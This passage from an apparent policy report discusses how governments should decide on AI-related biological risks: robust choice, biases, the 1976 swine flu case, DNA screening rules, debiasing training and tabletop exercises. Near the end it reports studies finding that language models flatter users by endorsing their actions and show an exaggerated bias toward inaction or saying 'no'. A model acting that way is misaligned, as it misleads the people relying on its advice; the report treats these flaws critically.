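Robust choice means looking for an option that does acceptably well in many scenarios, even if it is not the best in any. Researchers at RAND developed methods for this in the early 2000s that use computers to test a plan against thousands of possible futures and find the ones in which it fails. In the example, the safeguard is clearly robust only if it hardly slows research. The minister would therefore try to redesign it, perhaps by giving known laboratories quick access, until it was worth having even at the lowest estimate of the probability.

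The best argument for robust choice is that people can agree on a plan without agreeing on the probability. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible and someone who expects an attack within five years can support the same measure. The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the scenarios and decide what counts as acceptable. A finance ministry might regard a loss of $1.85 billion in the lowest scenario as insurance and accept it, while a research council might reject it. There may also be no robust option, or only weak ones that everyone accepts because they do little.

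RAND's 2026 biosecurity strategy targets events at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. It combines nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them. Combining measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three measures that each stop 50% of attackers would together stop 87.5% if their failures were independent, but only 50% if the same attackers could evade all three.

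### Whether precaution corrects for bias

People sometimes defend precaution as a way to correct bad judgement. The legal scholar David Dana argued in *A Behavioral Economic Defense of the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that people give too much weight to losses that are certain and immediate, and too little to losses that are uncertain and distant. A company may therefore give too much weight to the cost of a safeguard, which it can calculate within a week, and too little to an epidemic that might never happen and whose victims are unknown. A rule that favours precaution could offset this bias.

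Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle often comes from bias. He argues that people believe it gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They fear a new technology's dangers, which are easy to picture, and miss the benefits they will lose without it. Koplin and colleagues raise a similar question about gene editing, where it is unclear whether people should be more cautious about using the technology or about failing to use it. The same question arises for AI in biology.

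Both arguments can be right about different people. Suppose everyone has to triple their estimate of the risk. This would correct the estimate of an engineer who has seen only harmless questions and put the risk at a third of its true size. But a minister who has just had a frightening briefing and put the risk at three times its true size would end up at nine times its true size. A general preference for precaution helps only if most of the people who use it underestimate the risk, and we don't know which way officials err about AI and biology. It would be safer to look for specific errors in the decision at hand, such as leaving out the value of lost research.

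### How people choose between safeguards

A minister can accept the estimates, pick a sensible rule and still choose badly, because several biases affect how people value the outcomes. One is scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, which also appeared in the survey about drinking water. In a study reported in 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told separate groups that the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

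If officials think the same way, they will spend about as much on a safeguard that prevents 30 expected deaths as on one that prevents 3,000. There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is usually this strong. Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. The researchers also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, which would seem similar to anyone thinking in percentages. Richard Carson, an economist who has defended such surveys, reviewed the research in 1997 and found that people offered more for larger benefits in most studies. But the increase is often much less than proportional, as it was for drinking water. An adviser can reduce the problem by showing the minister several safeguards side by side, with the expected deaths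 each would prevent.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill some children. Many people said they would refuse the vaccine unless it was much safer than the disease. The highest vaccine risk that reluctant participants would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000, which means they would let the disease kill 10 children rather than use a vaccine that killed six. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) found little sign of the bias when they asked the questions differently, so it may be less common than the original experiment suggests.

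In AI policy, the bias could work in either direction. A company that sees releasing a model as acting and withholding it as doing nothing may pay too little attention to the patients the model would have helped. A minister who sees passing a new law as acting may blame herself if someone dies because the law delayed a medicine, but blame only the attacker for an attack the law could have prevented. She can check for this bias by asking whether she would repeal the law if it were already in force.

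People also like to eliminate a risk, even when they could save more lives by reducing a larger one. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two plans prevented six cases. The third prevented only five, but these included all four at the second site, and 42% of people ranked it above at least one of the better plans.

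A government could make the mistake of closing one route to a biological attack completely while neglecting the rest. If one route causes 100 expected deaths a year and another causes 1,000, cutting the second by a fifth saves twice as many lives as eliminating the first. Eliminating a risk can have other advantages. After the world eradicated smallpox, countries could stop routine vaccination, which a 99% reduction would not have allowed. But closing one route to a biological attack would not let a government stop watching for others, because someone could still find a new one.

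Discounting means giving less weight to costs and benefits the later they arrive. Richard Thaler (1981) asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply annual interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so people were most impatient about short delays. Someone who applied the one-year rate to safeguards would reject a measure costing $1 billion now unless it brought more than $3 billion of benefits in a year.

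Thaler's questions were hypothetical and about small sums, and people may think differently about lives. In surveys by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in the early 1990s, the typical respondent valued one life saved today above 40 saved in a hundred years. Shane Frederick (2003) showed that the answer depends heavily on the question, and that with some wordings most people value present and future lives equally. Some discounting is sensible in any case, because a safeguard against today's models may be useless in ten years, and better vaccines may have reduced the danger by then. An adviser should state these reasons openly and put numbers on them, because a high discount rate can otherwise hide a preference for leaving the problem to a later government.

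### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus related to the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers there. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating all Americans before the next winter. He argued in a memo that the government could bear an unnecessary expense better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided the roughly $135 million he had asked for.

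Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the programme for the government and found, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), that nobody had asked the scientific advisers how likely a pandemic was. The advisers' private estimates seem to have ranged from 2% to 20%. In his memo, Sencer used the phrase "strong possibility", which doesn't specify a probability.

On the information available in March, buying the vaccine was easy to defend under expected loss, precaution or minimax regret, even if a pandemic was unlikely. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 70,000 Americans, a common estimate for the 1957 pandemic, and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. Even if the probability of a pandemic was only 2%, the programme would have saved 700 lives in expectation, at under $200,000 each.

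The planners did not agree on what would make them reconsider. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked when they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. He never got a proper answer. By the end of the summer, the virus had not caused outbreaks anywhere else, including during the southern hemisphere's winter. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and at first supported the programme, now favoured storing the vaccine. Those who wanted to continue feared that flu could spread faster than officials could hand out doses. This was a serious argument, but it was less persuasive after months without an outbreak.

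Vaccination began on 1 October. Three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after being vaccinated, and several states stopped giving the vaccine. Officials had not prepared the public for the coincidental deaths that were bound to occur when so many old people were being vaccinated. In December doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and later studies found about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, or more than 400 cases in all.

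Hindsight makes the programme look worse than it was, because the same plan would have saved many lives if the virus had spread. The government's avoidable mistake was to treat a decision to make the vaccine as a decision to use it. It could have bought the vaccine in March and agreed to start injections only if the virus appeared outside Fort Dix. This would have somewhat slowed the response to a pandemic, but since none came, it would have avoided the side effects.

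### Commitments triggered by evidence

An evidence-triggered commitment is a promise to take a particular action if particular evidence appears. It lets people who disagree about a risk postpone part of the argument. A sceptic who expects the evidence never to appear gives up little by agreeing, and someone who is worried gets a promise of action without having to win the debate during a crisis.

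The commitment should specify what evidence would trigger action, who will judge that evidence, what action will follow, how quickly, and what would reverse the decision. For example, a government might promise to require companies to verify users of advanced biology features within 90 days if a laboratory trial shows that current models raise novices' success rate by ten percentage points. It might also promise to drop the requirement if two later trials, both large enough to detect such an effect, do not find one.

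It is hard to decide what evidence should trigger a response. A trigger that required a statistically significant result from the Active Site trial would probably have missed even a doubling of novices' odds of success. The trial's results also came out after companies had released newer models. A government can act on weaker evidence when a measure is reversible and imposes little burden, and require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. For example, benchmark scores might justify closer monitoring, while a ban on releasing a model would need much stronger evidence.

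OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other software. OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for any model with "High" biological capability, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help to cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level, but treated it as High as a precaution. This fits the Rio version of precaution, since OpenAI did not use the lack of proof as a reason to wait. It also fits minimax regret, because unnecessary safeguards would block some legitimate questions but could be loosened later, whereas the harm from wrongly waiting might have been irreversible.

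Whether a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. In the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model can help experts a great deal without helping them create something new. But a minister who heard only that the threshold had not been crossed might think the model posed little danger. Anthropic restricted Fable's answers about biology without waiting for the threshold to be crossed.

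A weakness of these triggers is that the companies write them and can change them. Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for the change, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival releases a similar model. But the pledge was supposed to hold even when competition meant that pausing would hurt the company's business. Companies do have to revise thresholds as they learn more, but outsiders could trust the revisions more if each company published its reasons before it knew how its next model had scored.

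SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that developers often decide for themselves what outside testers may examine, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It recommends that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys, and offer legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. SecureBio designs such tests, so it would benefit from the requirement, but its account of the government's response to Anthropic's Fable is a good argument for agreeing on triggers early. After Anthropic released the model to the public, officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards and use it to attack computer systems. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to block foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions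 but kept the right to reimpose them.

The officials may have been right to worry, but nobody outside could tell what evidence had led to the order or what would end it. SecureBio thinks a similar scramble over biology would be more dangerous, because biological ability is harder to measure and is unlikely to cross a single clear line. It also points out that someone still has to decide who may declare a threshold crossed. The company has a reason not to declare it, while a minister might do so in response to the latest headline.

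### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening means checking whether an order for synthetic DNA resembles a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The idea is older than today's AI. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002, and a group of suppliers set up voluntary checks in 2009. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American measures that followed the poliovirus work as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government.

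The open letter of June 2026 asks Congress to make screening mandatory for both DNA orders and the machines that make DNA. It also asks suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. They include people who disagree strongly about AI, and the text, published in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), leaves that disagreement open. It calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and says that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI".

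This is an argument from robust choice. Screening helps even if the risk from AI is disputed, because it blocks a step that many attackers would still need if AI adds a great deal of risk, and it guards against people who could cause harm without AI if it adds none. The argument also depends on a low cost. The letter calls screening one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures but gives no figure, and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that typical screening produces many false alarms, which need expensive human review. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers, so the AI company heads who signed were largely recommending a burden for another industry. The suppliers who signed are better evidence that the cost is bearable, although large firms that already screen would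 also gain from a rule that forced cheaper competitors to do the same. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of such a law.

The US government already had a policy for federally funded researchers, a framework it issued in April 2024. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement, the November 2026 policy, came out 15 months after the order's deadline and will not be fully in force until October 2027.

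Screening applies to sequences of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Suppliers must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must not run a job unless a verified system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

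Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), summarises scientists' comments to the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who assembled the box of test tubes, also welcomed the policy, but he thinks a determined buyer could still get around the minimum length and expects much more work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover new DNA-making machines but not the many already in labs, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it.

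Attackers can also choose where to buy. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still have up to a 28% chance of getting a dangerous order filled (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would have a much better chance, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information hard to find. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, where American rules don't directly apply. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to keep their American customers.

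These gaps reduce the benefit of screening, but it may still be worthwhile. In the example, if Righetti's estimate is right, a measure that costs $100 million a year and hardly slows research would be worth having even if it removed only 1% of the added risk. If his estimate is 100 times too high, that reduction in risk would be worth only $10 million a year. The measure might still justify its cost by preventing attacks that don't involve AI, which his figure of 12,000 deaths leaves out.

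The November policy fits robust choice fairly well, because it lets most research continue and would be useful whether or not AI raises the risk. The July 2026 policy on high-risk life science relies more on precaution. According to Nextgov, the research it rules out includes dangerous gain-of-function work, which gives pathogens new abilities. Refusing to fund a whole category of research can make sense if the worst outcome is a pandemic and the benefits are small or available in safer ways. The downside of refusing is harder to see than the downside of screening, because nobody can count the findings from studies that never took place.

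The DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is a long time given how quickly AI is changing. Still, a fixed date is better than none, and the planners of 1976 had none. The government could add triggers for revision based on evidence it will collect anyway. NIST is due to test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get past them. The government could promise to revise the standards within six months if more than a tenth of those attempts succeed. It could also promise to simplify the checks for known laboratories if the tests go well but suppliers are holding up thousands of legitimate orders.

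## Training judgement and rehearsing decisions

A government can agree in advance what evidence would make it act, but people still have to judge whether a laboratory trial or an unusual outbreak meets that standard. Training, a fixed method for working through the evidence, or a rehearsal of the crisis might help them judge better. Before spending a day on any of these, officials should ask how much it helps, how long the improvement lasts, and whether it extends to a catastrophe that none of them has experienced.

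### What a single session can do

Psychologists long doubted that short training could reduce bias. People often learned to avoid an error in the kind of problem they had practised but kept making it in other kinds. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reported more encouraging results from two experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency.

In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both covered three biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. The video explained the biases and suggested remedies. The game did too, but also had players make decisions, gave them feedback on how biased their choices had been, and set them practice problems. In the second experiment, another 238 people played a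 game or watched a video about anchoring and two other biases. The researchers tested everyone before the training, right after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later.

| | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

Immediately after the training, people who had watched a video recognised examples of each bias better than players did, but the players' own answers had improved more. Practice with personal feedback seems to help people avoid biases, which is evidently not the same as learning their names.

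The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test for the second or third time. About a fifth of the participants dropped out before the follow-up. Several of the researchers had helped make the games, although independent analysts checked the results.

Effects are smaller in trials with a comparison group. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student was less biased than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of error in its design, and studies that found no benefit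 may be missing because nobody published them.

Longer courses may do more. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, compared students who practised particular rules of reasoning for a semester with students in philosophy classes without this practice. The trained students showed less bias on four of the five rules, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the gains lasted up to 16 months. They did no better on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Ministers won't have time for a semester-long course, but the analysts who write their briefings could take one.

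### Whether training changes a later decision

People may reason well in a test of bias because they know what the tester is looking for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to remove that cue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students in France signed up to play the first detective game. Separately, their teachers gave them a case about whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. Some students happened to play before they did the case and others were due to play afterwards, and nobody told them the two were connected.

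The case, in which students decide whether to race, imitates the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperature at each engine failure and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Together, the graphs show that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold weather. Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. (This is a 19% reduction, as one copy of the abstract says, though another copy says 29%.) Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did almost as well as those who had trained within the previous 11 days.

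This is good evidence that an hour and a half of training can affect a decision in a different setting weeks later. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because students chose their own sessions and the trained group also did better on a short test of reflective thinking. The result held when the researchers adjusted for that difference. It also held among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case, who are less likely to have differed in other ways. But the field setting was still a classroom, and most of the trained students got the answer wrong.

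Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran the study closest to government work, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. They recruited 71 analysts, more than half of those who prepare one European country's national risk assessment, and got usable answers from 56. The analysts heard a 15-minute lecture on bias and then worked through the racing case as a group. Their confirmation bias fell on general questions and on questions about floods and terrorism. It fell by about as much as that of 116 students who had the same training.

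The analysts had also started out less biased than the students, even on subjects outside their work, which the researchers had not expected. Even after training, though, they gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions. Their estimates of their own bias were unrelated to their actual bias, so an office should not let people decide for themselves whether they need the training. The researchers tested everyone on the same day and had no untrained group, so the study cannot show how long the improvement lasts or how much of it came from repeating the test.

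### Training, teams and scores in forecasting

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on probability because organisers can compare each forecast with what happened. An American intelligence research agency began running a tournament on world events in 2011, and the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that under an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained group in each of four years. An 11% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.178. Collins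 writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that training people to overcome bias works, and that this result is a rare exception.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's success to training, teamwork and tracking. The training was in probability and taught people to look for a reference class and to average several estimates. In teams, forecasters shared information and explained their reasons. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than people who worked alone. Tracking is the paper's term for putting the top 2% of forecasters into teams together after a year of scores, after which they became even more accurate.

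The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years. Typical officials may have more to learn than these volunteers did, or less interest in learning it.

Nobody knows whether these gains carry over to rare catastrophes, because scores barely separate one small probability from another. If no epidemic happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to notice once scores are averaged across many questions. In *Superforecasting*, an article for business readers, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) advise companies not to try to improve predictions that are "seemingly impossible". Predictions of the annual chance of an engineered pandemic may be among these. Training is more likely to help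 with questions that will soon have a known answer, such as when a screening rule will take effect.

### Four methods to use on a real problem

Structured methods make people take steps they might otherwise skip. Intelligence agencies and companies have adopted many of them, usually before anyone tested whether they work.

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Suppose a department plans to have DNA screening in force within a year. The leader says that the year is over and screening has failed. Everyone spends five minutes silently writing down possible reasons. They take turns reading out one reason each until all are listed, then change the plan to deal with the most serious problems. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the method, thinks it frees people to voice doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal.

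Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment did not test whether participants improved the plan. Supporters of the method often say that it makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of an outcome, but the 1989 experiment behind that claim measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether those reasons were right.

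*Considering the opposite* is simpler. Before settling on a view, a person asks what would make it wrong, or whether she would have accepted the same study if it had found the reverse. Charles Lord and colleagues (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Both sides' views became more extreme, even when the researchers told them to be as fair as a judge. The views of people who asked themselves how they would have rated each study if it had found the opposite did not become more extreme.

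Asking people for too many reasons they might be wrong can backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) told people how a nineteenth-century war had ended and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced than those asked for two that the real outcome had been predictable, apparently because they struggled to think of ten. An adviser should therefore ask a minister for two reasons she might be wrong rather than a long list.

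In *reference-class forecasting*, the forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, and uses that range of outcomes as her first estimate. She then adjusts it for anything unusual about the present case, but only as far as the evidence supports. For the screening plan, she would look up how late earlier safety rules of the same kind had been. One such case is the American DNA policy, which came out 15 months after its deadline.

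In comparisons on real projects, the method predicted cost and duration better than common alternatives, and forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who mentioned comparable cases tended to be more accurate. But it can still fail badly. An early British forecast using the method gave an 80% chance that a planned tram line in Edinburgh would cost no more than £400 million. The city eventually built a line on a partly different route, which cost £776 million. The method is of little use for catastrophes without precedent.

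*Analysis of competing hypotheses* comes from Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA. Analysts list every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. For an unusual outbreak, the explanations might be a natural origin, a laboratory accident and a deliberate release. A rising number of patients fits all three, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. Analysts favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. They also check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be mistaken or faked.

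Tests of this method have been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience in analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) found that British intelligence analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy far more in the same study. Many analysts gave the competing explanations probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Correcting this and then averaging the analysts' answers cut the error by 61%. An office can make a similar correction in a few minutes. If an analyst gives the three explanations 60%, 40% and 20%, the total is 120%, and dividing each figure by 1.2 gives 50%, 33% and 17%. The grid may still be worth keeping as a record of what the analysts considered, but agencies have little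 reason to expect it to make their judgements more accurate.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Davies and Roy-Stang also suggest remedies for the biases in their review. Some are for individuals, such as listing more options than first come to mind before choosing one. Others change the system that supplies the information. An office could randomize the order of options in each board member's copy of a report, since people remember the first and last items best. It could also require developers to document several possible risks before they decide which safeguards to build.

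Some of these remedies rest on experiments in other fields. Graphs, for example, have helped people weigh base rates properly. But Davies and Roy-Stang did not test any remedy on people who make decisions about AI, and they chose the biases by how relevant they seemed. They present the remedies as a starting point for research.

Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that people judge probabilities better after drawing samples from them, and propose interactive tools that let users sample possible futures for AI. These tools could do harm if an office used them carelessly for rare events. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance, someone who draws 100 futures has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰). That person may become more inclined to ignore the risk, as people often do when they learn the odds of a gamble from experience. A picture of 1,000 squares with one coloured in would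 show the same probability without depending on luck.

### Two exercises on AI and biology

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a fictional crisis in their own or assigned roles. O'Prey, Teran and their co-authors describe the exercise about an engineered enterovirus that the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran in February 2025. Its 14 participants included the head and a senior scientist of a synthetic DNA company, AI policy specialists from China, the director of a German military laboratory, and former American security officials.

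The organisers revealed the story in three stages. In the first, a fictional country had an outbreak with signs of genetic engineering, and 821 people had died. Four weeks later, the toll was almost 10,000, and investigators had traced the virus to an extremist group that included trained scientists. The group had used biological design tools and bought its supplies by posing as a start-up. In the last stage, a year after that, 60 million people had died and a vaccine was on its way.

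The organisers concluded that existing security arrangements could not handle such threats, that the scenario was plausible enough to justify early action, and that countries needed an official international forum to discuss them. They recommended funding for research on safeguards, national institutes for AI safety and security, and greater use of AI to defend against disease. They also warned against undue limits on science.

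RAND ran the same scenario with many groups. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, a mix of senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, "Viral Uplift", somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus. A pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. According to RAND, exercises in the series imitate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Players must recommend what the government should do.

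The players' recommendations depended on a few early judgements. One was whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them. Another was whether to restrict AI models or act against the people and states that might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease.

Running the same scenario ten times is more informative than running it once. A single group of 14 people may ask for an international forum because one persuasive member suggested it. When groups that start from the same facts reach different recommendations, the organisers can trace which assumptions divided them. A government will probably find those assumptions more useful than the recommendations, because it can commission research on some of them.

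### What an exercise can and cannot teach

Exercises can show officials where they are mistaken about who has the authority to act. A health minister may discover that she cannot order a DNA supplier to hand over its records, or that two departments each expect the other to call the company whose model the attackers used. Exercises can also expose delays before a real emergency, such as when a vaccine order needs three signatures and one of the signatories is abroad.

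Players cannot learn the probability of the crisis from an exercise, because the organisers decided that it would happen. The death toll also depends on the organisers' choices. In the Munich scenario, the 60 million deaths came from an epidemiological model whose inputs they chose. The finding that the scenario is plausible reflects what the participants and other specialists believed about the technology. Those beliefs may well be right, but the exercise did not test them.

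Exercises may still change people's estimates. John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election, and each group then thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) had students imagine catching an invented disease. Students given familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were less likely to. An exercise with simulated newscasts makes a pandemic very easy to picture, so it may also make one seem more likely. The effect on officials after a day of discussion could be larger or smaller than the effect on students after a minute of imagining.

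Organisers can easily measure how much an exercise changes players' estimates of risk. Before it starts, each player writes down their estimate of the annual probability of a broad event, such as any deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Afterwards, the players answer again and name any fact that changed their minds. Suppose the median rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. If players explain that a DNA supplier told them how rarely anyone checks its customers, part of the rise may be justified. If they can cite only the story used in the exercise, the minister should use the original 0.3%.

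Rehearsing false alarms would also help. Both of these scenarios involve a real pandemic, so a player who urges drastic action early will seem right by the end. The officials who ran the 1976 swine flu programme might have benefited from practice at slowing down. Organisers could write two versions of a scenario with the same opening, one in which the outbreak spreads and one in which it dies out, and not tell players which version they are in until the end.

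Pausing halfway through an exercise might also help. Schippers and Rus (2021), in *Optimizing Decision-Making Processes in Times of COVID-19*, recommend that groups stop during a crisis to discuss their goals and how they are making decisions. They worry that governments concentrated on containing the virus and gave too little thought to other harms. Their article reviews earlier research and does not test the idea on policymakers, but a ten-minute pause is easy to add to an exercise.

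### AI as an aid to judgement

Even officials who haven't been trained to use AI models will probably ask them for help with estimates. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model on its forecasting benchmark had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If the trend continued, the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. Newer models may therefore forecast ordinary events as well as the best people do. As with people, skill at forecasting ordinary events is not evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes.

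A model can help even when its advice is poor. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One version of the assistant followed the habits of good forecasters, and the researchers told another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both improved participants' accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. The experiment used models from before 2025, and one unusual question strongly affected the results. Talking a problem through may have been part of the benefit.

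Models also share some human biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave people and several models the same moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than the people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Companies have since replaced those models, but an official can easily test a new one by asking whether the government should introduce a safeguard and then, in a separate conversation, whether it should repeal the same safeguard. If the model says no to both, its advice on that question is unreliable.

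Models also tend to agree with their users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. A minister who tells a model what she thinks and asks for comments may hear her own view repeated with better arguments. She will learn more if she asks for the two best reasons against it. Ten officials who consult the same model do not have ten independent opinions, so each should write down an estimate before consulting it.

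Using a model to help decide whether to regulate AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the company that trained the model may bear the cost of regulation. Even without any suspicion of tampering, an office should compare answers from several developers' models and should never let a model supply the estimate itself.

### A one-day programme

The programme below is for about 20 officials who will have to advise on biological risk. It puts practice first because the evidence for it is strongest.

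| Time | Activity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Everyone privately writes a probability for one precisely worded question, with reasons | Prevents anchoring and gives a baseline for the afternoon |
| 9:20 | 90 minutes of decisions and practice problems with personal feedback | Games with feedback did better than videos in the study by Morewedge and colleagues, and Sellier and colleagues found an effect weeks later |
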